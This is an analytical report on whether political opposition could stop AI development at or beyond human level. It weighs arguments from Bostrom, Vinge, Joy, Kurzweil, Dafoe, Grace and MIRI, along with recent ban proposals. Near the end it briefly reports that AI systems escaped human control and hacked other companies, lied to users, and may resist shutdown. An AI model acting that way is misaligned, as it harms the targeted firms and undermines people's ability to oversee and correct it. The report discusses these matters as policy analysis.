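# Would Political Opposition Stop AI Development at or Beyond Human Level?

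## The question and where it came from

Whether political opposition could stop the development of artificial intelligence (AI) at or beyond human level is a question in AI governance, the study of how states, companies and other bodies steer the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised it early on, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Most of the paper discusses how many operations per second a brain performs, when computers would catch up, and how soon researchers might learn enough about the brain to copy its methods. In two paragraphs near the end, he turns to whether people would build machines smarter than themselves if they could.

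He wrote that until AI reaches human level, the forces behind it "will easily overpower whatever resistance might be present". At human level and above, he thought it conceivable that "strong political forces" would oppose further development, because people might see such machines as a threat to the supremacy or even the survival of the human species. He expected development to continue if policy-makers could be sure that the machines would not endanger human interests. If they could not be sure, he thought it might well continue anyway, either because people might not mind machines gradually displacing them, or because the forces in favour might be so strong that a collective decision to ban the research "cannot be reached and successfully implemented".

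This report concerns the last of these possibilities. Bostrom hedged it with "might well" in the body of the paper, but he concluded more firmly that, without any guarantee that superior machines will be harmless, they "will probably be created nevertheless". His claim is therefore a forecast, with no date, that opposition will probably fail. The paper set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, and in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of it by 2033 at less than 50%. A delay of some years therefore wouldn't refute his forecast, though a ban that held for generations would. Some writers now expect no ban to succeed, some think opposition can halt development, and others expect it to slow development without stopping it.

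### What would count as stopping

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Companies and journalists usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though their definitions vary. Superintelligence is well beyond that level. Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people at almost everything, from making scientific discoveries to dealing with others and judging wisely. Large companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and they do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) adds that superintelligence could lead to cheap machines that substitute for almost all human labour, including scientific research, and to economic growth perhaps several orders of magnitude faster. Governments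 today argue about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

A pause is a time-limited or conditional stop to building more capable AI, for instance until developers can pass some safety test. A ban is an open-ended legal prohibition on building AI above some level, or on the research towards it. "Halt" means either one where the difference doesn't matter. Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth in capabilities without stopping it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October 2026 that AI executives had jointly called for a slowdown in research, which would be pacing. If opposition leads only to pacing, AI at or beyond human level arrives later and the 1998 forecast still holds.

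A halt also counts against the forecast only if politics causes it. AI research has stalled before because it lacked computing power and money. Bostrom quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who says that AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Computing grew cheaper, but budgets shrank just as fast, so for several decades the field worked with about one million instructions per second, which Moravec compares to the brain of an insect. Research could stall again if investors lose patience or current methods stop improving. That would delay superintelligence, but it would not be evidence of how strong political opposition is.

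A halt is political if developers would have carried on had governments and the public let them. Some cases will be mixed, since public hostility can frighten investors, and then the halt is political to the extent that the hostility caused it. A company's own restraint is a separate case. According to Live Science, safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision kept one product off the market but left OpenAI's rivals free to continue.

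### How close AI is to human level

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems carry out long technical tasks with little help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). METR published its latest update in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof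 of the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, and proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes. Humans still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

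The more impressive results in this record may not fully carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures from inside two AI companies, both at an 80% success rate. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Equal multiples on METR's scale also don't mean equal progress. Fithian found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. These findings don't refute the trend, but they do mean that a model with a week-long horizon can't simply take over a week of somebody's job.

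AI industry leaders disagree about whether a system with this profile counts as human-level. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, still puts AGI two to three years away, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'*. Hassabis would require AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

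People disagree partly about which humans AI should be compared with. In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, emphasized that very few people could have derived general relativity. As Johnson describes their argument in a university article, no person knows everything or solves every problem, so it is unfair to demand that of a machine. They grade the evidence in tiers, from conversation and basic literacy, through expert performance such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, to revolutionary discoveries. They argued that language models had reached the expert tier, and that demanding revolutionary discoveries confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead takes a well-educated adult as its standard and divides cognition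 into ten domains. GPT-5, now several generations old, scored 57%, with long-term memory storage a major weakness. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects human comparison altogether, because people differ too much in education, culture and tools to supply a fixed reference point, and human competence is itself adapted to a narrow range of tasks.

Researchers also disagree about the role of learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's test puts a system in unfamiliar puzzle environments with no instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, so the result depended heavily on the setup. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6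 Astra* (2026), accepted that the model was impressive but denied that the score proved general intelligence, because he expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. The researchers whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* also disagree widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came some years ago, when machines mastered language. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text than today's models. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

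The 1998 forecast depends on when AI reaches human level, a term that has proved to cover a wide range of abilities. If Chen and his co-authors are right, the stage at which opposition might grow strong has already begun, and the politics of 2026 is direct evidence on the forecast. If Hassabis is right, that stage is still two or three years off. But voters and legislators can react to lost jobs or a frightening accident whether or not the system that caused it counts as human-level.

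### Four steps to a halt

For opposition to stop AI at or beyond human level, four things have to happen:

1. Opposition grows strong enough, and does so before developers have built what it is meant to prevent.
2. At least one leading government decides on a halt.
3. Rival states join.
4. Governments enforce the halt, and it lasts.

The 1998 wording fits this breakdown fairly well. The "strong political forces" are the opposition, reaching a collective decision covers both the first government and its rivals, and implementing it is enforcement. The forecast comes true if any one of these four fails.

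Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps has a 0.7 chance of happening. The chance of all four is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24, so the halt would fail about three times in four even though each step is likely. For the halt to have even odds, each step would need a chance of about 0.84.

| Opposition | First government | Rivals join | Enforcement | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
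| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

In the bottom row, one low figure pulls down the combined result even though the others are high. Someone who believed those figures would learn little from another opinion poll and a lot from news about relations between the rival states.

Multiplying in this way is correct only if each number is conditional on the steps before it. Written out, with O for opposition, G for the first government, R for rivals and E for enforcement:

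P(halt) = P(O) × P(G given O) × P(R given O and G) × P(E given O, G and R)

The number for rivals has to be the chance that they join given that opposition is strong and a leading government has decided to stop. It is easy to mistakenly use the chance that they would join under today's conditions, which can be very different.

The steps may share a cause, such as a warning event, an accident or incident that makes the danger visible to the public and to politicians. Suppose there is an even chance of a severe one, and each step has a chance of 0.95 if it happens and 0.45 if it doesn't. Each step's average chance is still 0.7. But the chance of all four is about 0.81 with the event and 0.04 without it, which averages to 0.43. That is nearly double the 0.24 obtained by multiplying the four separate estimates.

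Dependence between the steps can also make a halt less likely. Bostrom and colleagues describe a race in which developers competing to reach superintelligence first become less willing to accept delays. If one country stops, a rival may see a chance to get ahead. If that prospect cuts the chance of rivals joining from 0.7 to 0.4 and the other probabilities stay the same, the overall chance of a halt falls to about 0.14. A late disaster might also produce overwhelming opposition only after the knowledge and hardware have spread too widely for anyone to police, and the more AI speeds up AI research, the sooner that point arrives.

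Later steps can influence earlier ones because governments look ahead. A government that doubts it could detect cheating abroad has less reason to stop at home, so better means of checking would raise the chance of a decision as well as the chance of enforcement. Two rivals might each refuse to act alone but agree to sign together. The first decision and the rivals' consent would then be one event, leaving three steps, which at 0.7 each give a total probability of 0.34. Dividing the process into eight steps at 0.7 each would lower the total to 0.06. The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice, so a total may be low only because the analyst counted many steps.

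A halt could also come about without the four-step chain. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility that one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to stabilise the world, by centralising control of a dangerous technology or by monitoring everyone else. A state in that position could impose a halt without its rivals' consent, so any chance of that outcome adds to the product of the four steps' probabilities.

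## The case that no ban could be agreed or kept

Writers who think no ban will succeed usually accept that many people may come to want one. They expect a ban to fail later, when rival states have to join it or governments have to enforce it. Most of them wrote between 1993 and 2015, before any company sold a general-purpose AI system, so they argued from how people, firms and states generally behave.

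### A payoff at every step

Bostrom answered "pretty confidently" that people would build superintelligence once they could, and his first reason was money. Each improvement in hardware or software is profitable as soon as it arrives, so nobody has to invest for decades before seeing a return. Computer companies fund the next generation of machines because they would otherwise lose customers to competitors, and the customers want better drugs, entertainment, and relief from boring or dangerous work. Armed forces also have reasons to want AI.

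He expected these incentives to grow as machines neared human level. Each improvement would then be worth far more, and funding would rise. AI systems would help to build better ones, and developers might copy a skill from one machine to the next without retraining. If he was right, funding would rise at about the time he thought strong opposition might appear, and the first superintelligence would follow soon after the first human-level system. A campaign that began only once human-level AI existed might therefore have little time to succeed.

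Bostrom also saw no natural point on the path at which opponents could plausibly say "hither but not further". If each model is only a little better than the last, any legal limit looks arbitrary, and a company just under it will ask why the next small step should be banned. But legislators often set arbitrary limits on things that vary smoothly. Speed limits and voting ages work tolerably well, even though nothing special happens at 50 kilometres an hour or on an eighteenth birthday. Smooth progress is probably a greater threat to a limit after it becomes law, because governments can raise it a little at a time, and no single increase is alarming enough to provoke a fight.

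He thinks some people wouldn't mind machines displacing humans. A few hundred of them couldn't outvote a hostile public, but they could keep the work going if they ran or funded the laboratories.

These are all reasons people will want superintelligence, but governments sometimes forbid things that people want very much. Concluding that a ban would fail also requires knowing how strong the opposition will be, and in 1998 there was hardly any opposition to measure.

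### Someone else will get there first

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that work towards greater-than-human intelligence would continue even if every government understood the danger and was in "deadly fear" of it. In his view, advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge used "Singularity" for the point at which this greater intelligence takes over progress and makes it too fast for existing models of the future to follow. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

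This objection is hard to answer if only one country bans the work, but it is weaker in the case Vinge chose, in which all governments are afraid. If they all forbid the work, "someone else" has to be a state that cheats in secret or a private group that hides from every state. Whether a state can cheat depends on how well the others can check, and whether a private group can compete depends on what the machine costs to build. Vinge estimated neither, but he expected the first such machines to need hardware much more powerful than a human brain, because writing the software would involve many false starts. That suggests large, expensive projects, which are harder to hide.

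Vinge also rejected a compromise in which governments would permit superhuman machines as long as their builders gave them strict rules of conduct. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He also listed routes to superhuman intelligence that a law against AI wouldn't cover, such as biological enhancement of the brain and close links between people and computers. Much of that work is done by people who don't see it as a step towards superhuman intelligence. If one of those routes succeeded, a ban on AI could be kept and still not prevent superhuman intelligence.

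Vinge's most sweeping claim is that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He supports this by appealing to competition, and further on he calls the Singularity an inevitable consequence of humans' natural competitiveness. But laws and treaties exist to restrain competition, and people disagree about whether they could do so in this case. Vinge assumed they couldn't. Twelve years later, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, called the scenario "a little extreme", though still "the most likely of the non-disasters".

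The philosopher David Chalmers heard the same reasoning from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent AI at or beyond human level, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. One conversation, in or before 2010, is weak evidence about policy, and the reasoning holds only if the United States would be stopping alone.

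### Joy's proposal and the replies to it

Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early proposal to stop development in an essay for the magazine *Wired*. He feared that the products of genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics might copy themselves and spread out of control. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", or limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it.

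Joy conceded that the new technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Uranium has to be mined and refined, but anyone can copy an idea. Nuclear work had separated fairly well into commercial and military parts, but the new technologies would not, so inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale inside companies that want to keep their secrets. An arms race would also be very hard to end once it began. Joy recalled that fear of a German atomic bomb had driven Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American bomb project, and that the project continued after Germany's defeat. He thought this was probably due to momentum, since the first test was so close. If that's right, an agreement between rivals may not be enough to stop AI, because a project can continue after the fear that started it has gone.

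The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared these fears and had helped to prompt Joy's. But Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, rejected the remedy. He wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". That is true of a country that stops while others continue, but if all countries stop together, none falls behind. Everyone would still lose the benefits, which also mattered to Kurzweil. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments had been cancelled.

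He also argued that there was no single project to shut down. He described nanotechnology as the "inevitable result" of a trend towards smaller components across all of technology, and said countless teams were pursuing it for different ends. The point about many teams also applies to AI, at least for the chips and methods it shares with ordinary computing. Calling the result inevitable adds nothing to the argument, because a trend continues only if nobody interrupts it, and Joy was proposing to interrupt it.

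Kurzweil also objected that a ban would push the work underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation and leave "less stable, less responsible practitioners" with a monopoly on dangerous expertise. This is a serious worry about any ban that some developers could evade. But he assumed that hidden work would go on "unimpeded", when a hidden laboratory can't advertise for staff, sell its product or raise money on a stock exchange. If secrecy makes the work much slower, even a ban that some developers evade would delay the technology.

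Kurzweil later added that relinquishing whole fields of technology would require a totalitarian state. This is a different kind of claim, because it implies that some government could enforce a ban, though only by means most people would reject. What people will accept depends on how frightened they are.

In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil also accepted narrower bans, or "fine-grained" relinquishment. One of his examples was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not develop anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. He thought he and Joy disagreed, if at all, only about how broad a ban should be. A ban on AI above some level could count as narrow or broad, depending on how much ordinary computing it would have to restrict.

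One can also oppose a ban without believing that it would fail. Kurzweil and Dertouzos both rejected Joy's proposal in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange in *Technology Review*. Michael Dertouzos, of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, thought people were so bad at judging where a technology leads that they shouldn't give one up on reasoning alone. He doubted forecasters for the same reason, and objected when they presented wild ideas to the public "as inevitable, or even likely". He wrote that nobody had grounds to say whether machine intelligence would come.

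### Selection over the long run

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a more careful argument in 2015. Technological determinism is, roughly, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Many scholars who study particular inventions reject this view because they find people arguing, choosing and sometimes refusing. Dafoe thought both sides could be right at different scales. Choice and politics may settle what happens within one country over a decade, but economic and military competition limits which choices survive across many societies over a long time. He called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

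Suppose ten states could each adopt a technology that makes its user richer and stronger, and all ten would rather live without it. If one adopts it anyway, the others have a stronger neighbour. Some copy the technology, and those that refuse lose trade, influence or territory. After a few generations, nearly everyone lives in a society that uses it, though hardly anyone wanted that.

This improves on Vinge's version because it needs only one defector, however restrained the others are. It also makes its assumptions clear. There must be several independent competitors. If the leading powers act together, there may be nobody strong enough to punish them for abstaining. The technology must also strengthen whoever adopts it. A state that builds a superintelligence and loses control of it gains nothing, although leaders who wrongly expect an advantage might still race to build one. Selection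 also takes time, usually a lot, unless states foresee the outcome and adopt the technology early.

Bostrom made a similar long-run claim, the technological completion conjecture, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If "effort" means effort towards one particular technology, the conjecture is close to a truism, because people who never stop trying to build something possible will probably build it in the end. On that reading, the conjecture would not apply if a ban held, because the effort would have ceased.

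The wording better fits a broader reading, in which "effort" means science and technology as a whole. A world that banned superintelligence but kept developing chips, software and neuroscience would then still meet the condition, and Bostrom would be predicting that it gets superintelligence anyway. That is plausible, because progress in neighbouring fields makes superintelligence cheaper and easier to build. But on this reading the conjecture already includes the claim that no selective ban lasts for ever, so it cannot be independent evidence for that claim.

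### When the opposition is fierce

Chalmers, writing in 2010, took opposition more seriously than Vinge had. He asked what might stop successive generations of machines from progressing from human level to superintelligence. Intelligence might have a ceiling, or each gain might lead to a smaller one. Machines might get better at designing machines but not at anything else people care about. He thought the most serious obstacle was that people might be able to continue but not do so. A disaster or a shortage of resources could cause this, but he considered motives the most likely cause. Most people might not want to build such machines, or governments might use legal, financial or military means to prevent it.

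Chalmers doubted only that prevention could succeed indefinitely, and he didn't argue the point at length. He considered the reply that a single machine above human level would be enough to lead to superintelligence if it badly wanted to create something better still. He accepted this if that machine came first, but if others already existed, he thought they might control it and prevent that outcome. So on his account, one breach of a ban would not necessarily lead to superintelligence.

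In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected opposition to lead to a world war late in this century that would kill billions of people. "Artilects" are his name for machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. "Cosmists" want to build them, "Terrans" want to prevent it, and "Cyborgs" want to turn themselves into artilects. In his scenario, as household robots get cleverer every year, the dispute spreads from specialists to the public and political parties form around it. Then opponents begin to assassinate executives and burn robot factories. The Terrans know that they can't win once artilects exist, so they have to strike first. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves in advance.

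The numbers behind this are weak. He estimated the death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million), but three wars are too few to predict the size of a fourth. He also asked his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, and they usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines don't represent the public, and he noticed that most of them were ambivalent. His point about the deadline is better, because opponents who believe they'll be powerless after a certain date have a strong reason to act before it. But they could use the time to press for a treaty instead of going to war.

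De Garis's account also undercuts his case against a peaceful ban. He gave military rivalry as the strongest force behind artilects, since neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could let the other get ahead. Yet he has the Terrans seize a global government, which he thought likely to exist by mid-century, and under a single government there would be no rival ministries to keep the race going. He also did not say which side would win. If the Terrans won, opposition would have stopped AI, though with horrifying consequences. Among the Cosmists' arguments, he listed the claim that artilects are inevitable "because we will choose to do it", which assumes its conclusion.

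### How long a ban would have to last

People campaigning for a halt today may care more about the next ten or twenty years than about whether Bostrom's undated forecast eventually comes true, and the odds can be very different over short and long periods. Suppose a worldwide ban is already in force and has a fixed chance p of breaking down each year. Its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of breakdown each year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 100 years |
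|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

If the ban has a 2% chance of failing each year, it will probably last twenty years but probably not a hundred. One can therefore accept everything Dafoe and Bostrom wrote about the long run and still expect a twenty-year halt to hold once states agree to it.

The yearly chance of failure needn't stay at 2%. If better chips and methods make evasion easier, so that the figure doubles every ten years, the ban has about a 54% chance of lasting twenty years and a 4% chance of lasting forty. If habit and better inspection instead halve the figure every ten years, the ban has about a 67% chance of lasting for ever. The claim that every ban must eventually fail therefore needs a further premise, that evasion will get easier faster than enforcement improves. Kurzweil came closest to supplying one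 when he claimed that technology improves exponentially. But the same progress would help inspectors, and he himself recommended computer-assisted surveillance to protect against misuse.

Rivalry and profit count for more against a halt of ten or twenty years, because competitors and investors don't take generations to react. They are mainly reasons why states might never sign, and are weaker evidence about how long a signed agreement would last. A short halt also requires less sacrifice from signatories, since a country that stops for ten years alongside its rivals only delays the new drugs and the profits.

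A temporary ban may also delay superintelligence by less time than it lasts. Bostrom pointed out that once human-level AI exists, it will think faster as processors improve, even if nobody changes the software. If governments stopped the training of new models for ten years but left chip-makers alone, developers would start again with much better machines, and the ban would probably delay superintelligence by less than ten years.

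## The case that political opposition can bring a halt

People who think political opposition could halt AI rarely predict that it will. They argue that leaders would have the motive and the means to stop superintelligence if they came to believe it would probably kill everyone, including its makers. Vinge thought competition would keep development going even if governments were in "deadly fear" of it. Advocates of a halt reply that nobody has a reason to compete to build something that would kill them too.

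### Racing for something that kills the winner

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, addressed people who feared extinction from AI but wouldn't consider slowing it down. She argued that there is no underlying economic pressure to build a machine that does its owner no good. This includes a superintelligence that would probably destroy its maker, though somebody might still build one by mistake.

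She compared three games between two rivals who each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she calls a suicide race, both players lose ten units as soon as either builds. In the third game, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the arms race goes ahead as usual. One player's payoffs are:

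| | Arms race | 50% risk | Suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds alone | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Holds back while the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the other player does, while in the suicide race it is never better. With a 50% risk, each player does best by copying the other: if the rival holds back, holding back gives a payoff of 0 rather than −1, and if the rival builds, building gives −6 rather than −10.

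Grace made up the numbers, and the result depends on them. If p is the risk of destruction, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is positive if p is below 45%. Building against a rival who also builds is worth −1 − 10p, which beats −10 if p is below 90%. If p is between 45% and 90%, each side does best by copying the other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. At that level, Grace's game is an ordinary arms race.

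But she counted extinction as no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction is ten times worse, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90%, because a player who holds back while the rival builds runs the same risk of extinction. A 10% risk could then be enough to keep two rivals from starting, but it wouldn't make either stop while the other continued.

Leaders' beliefs matter more than the true odds. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A president who believes that is treating AI development as an arms race. Grace, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), thinks the AI itself may eventually win.

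Grace's 2022 essay also included a more detailed model, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case, unsafe AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival put all its effort into speed. Going as slowly as possible was still best, because half of one player's safety work also protected the other. This result depends on the rival using that safety work. Grace called her models flawed and claimed only that racing isn't obviously the right choice.

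### Few people to stop, if anyone tries

Kurzweil's point that countless teams were at work applies less to frontier AI than to nanotechnology. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their proposal would restrict.

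Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would slow progress by a decent amount, though she admitted she had little evidence. A leader who stopped might lose staff and customers to other laboratories. Grace also doubted that coordination requires a world government. Countries with quite different cultures have arrived at similar restrictions without an explicit agreement, as with human cloning, and stigma can keep people from doing work that the law allows. The rules don't have to be clever either, because regulators who misunderstand an industry can still slow it down.

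In the 50% game, each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If both expect a race, both race, so believing that a halt is impossible can help prevent one. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen even without him. Grace saw the same fatalism, which she called a "can't do attitude", among people worried about AI. Some had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed an agreement between countries as delusional. She argued that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restricting AI, China is well placed to propose a mutual slowdown.

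This argument works only where both players would rather stop together than race. If leaders think the risk is small and the prize is large, hope for a treaty won't change what they do. Grace "could go either way" on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea. She thought huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, but that even this could be worthwhile, partly because public opinion can change quickly.

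### A worldwide ban that includes research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to stop AI development for much longer than that. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of the book's online supplement, they call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward". They say the ban has to be global because one superintelligence anywhere would kill everybody.

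They would also ban research into better algorithms. In *Why a research ban?*, they note that a single 2017 paper set off the boom in language models by describing an algorithm that suited commercial chips. If another breakthrough let people train a powerful AI on consumer hardware, a ban would have to become far more intrusive and would fail sooner. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Ten years at that rate would cut the number by a factor of about 59,000, so a limit on large training runs alone would gradually stop working.

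Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a law against publishing clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. The 99.9% figure is a guess. At that rate, only ten of 10,000 skilled researchers would defy the law, though it is least likely to deter those who care most about the work. Ten people in hiding without funding would still make much slower progress than companies spending billions.

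Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement along these lines, led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research towards more capable general models. People could continue using existing AI, and developers could build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The halt might last decades. One possible condition for lifting it is a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

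Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a ban on superhuman AI to hold for ever. In the Q&A for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No" when asked whether a monitoring regime could do so, and suggest that making humans smarter might help to solve alignment. The ban has to last only until someone knows how to build such an AI safely, though nobody can say how long that would take.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

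A much shorter text has attracted wider support. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit released in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments could lift it only after two conditions were met:

1. There is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably.
2. There is strong public buy-in.

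The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute also lists the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the Democrat Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and seven former members of Congress from both parties. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) counted five Nobel laureates and more than 50,000 signatories within weeks. The Statement's website gives a total of 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

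That is a small number for a worldwide petition, and signing takes little effort. The variety of signatories is better evidence, because it suggests that a coalition for a halt could cross party lines. The Statement's wording probably helped attract such a varied group, because it leaves open who would judge the scientific consensus, how governments would enforce the prohibition and what research would remain legal. People who agree on the Statement could still disagree about any of these.

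The prohibition is, strictly speaking, a pause, because it has conditions for ending. But a prohibition that lasted until the first condition was met would still count against Bostrom's forecast, even if superintelligence followed, because people would have waited for something close to a guarantee of safety.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have written a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on AI data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026 (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its new model Astra, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*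 (2026). They unveiled the bill itself on 23 September.

Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that AI systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies. It also pointed to OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if its technology outgrew its ability to operate safely, and to similar commitments by Meta and Anthropic.

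The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold, including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. That wording covers human-level AI, so it might apply to products on sale today if Chen and his co-authors are right about language models.

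Roll Call also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators. Scher and colleagues point out that current models already lie to their users, so a ban would go much further than a warning.

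A separate, temporary pause would apply to advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. It would start at once and last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would monitor frontier systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

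Since the pause has no end date, its length would depend largely on the president who set up the department. A president who wanted a long pause could leave posts empty, and one who wanted no pause could fill them quickly and issue weak rules.

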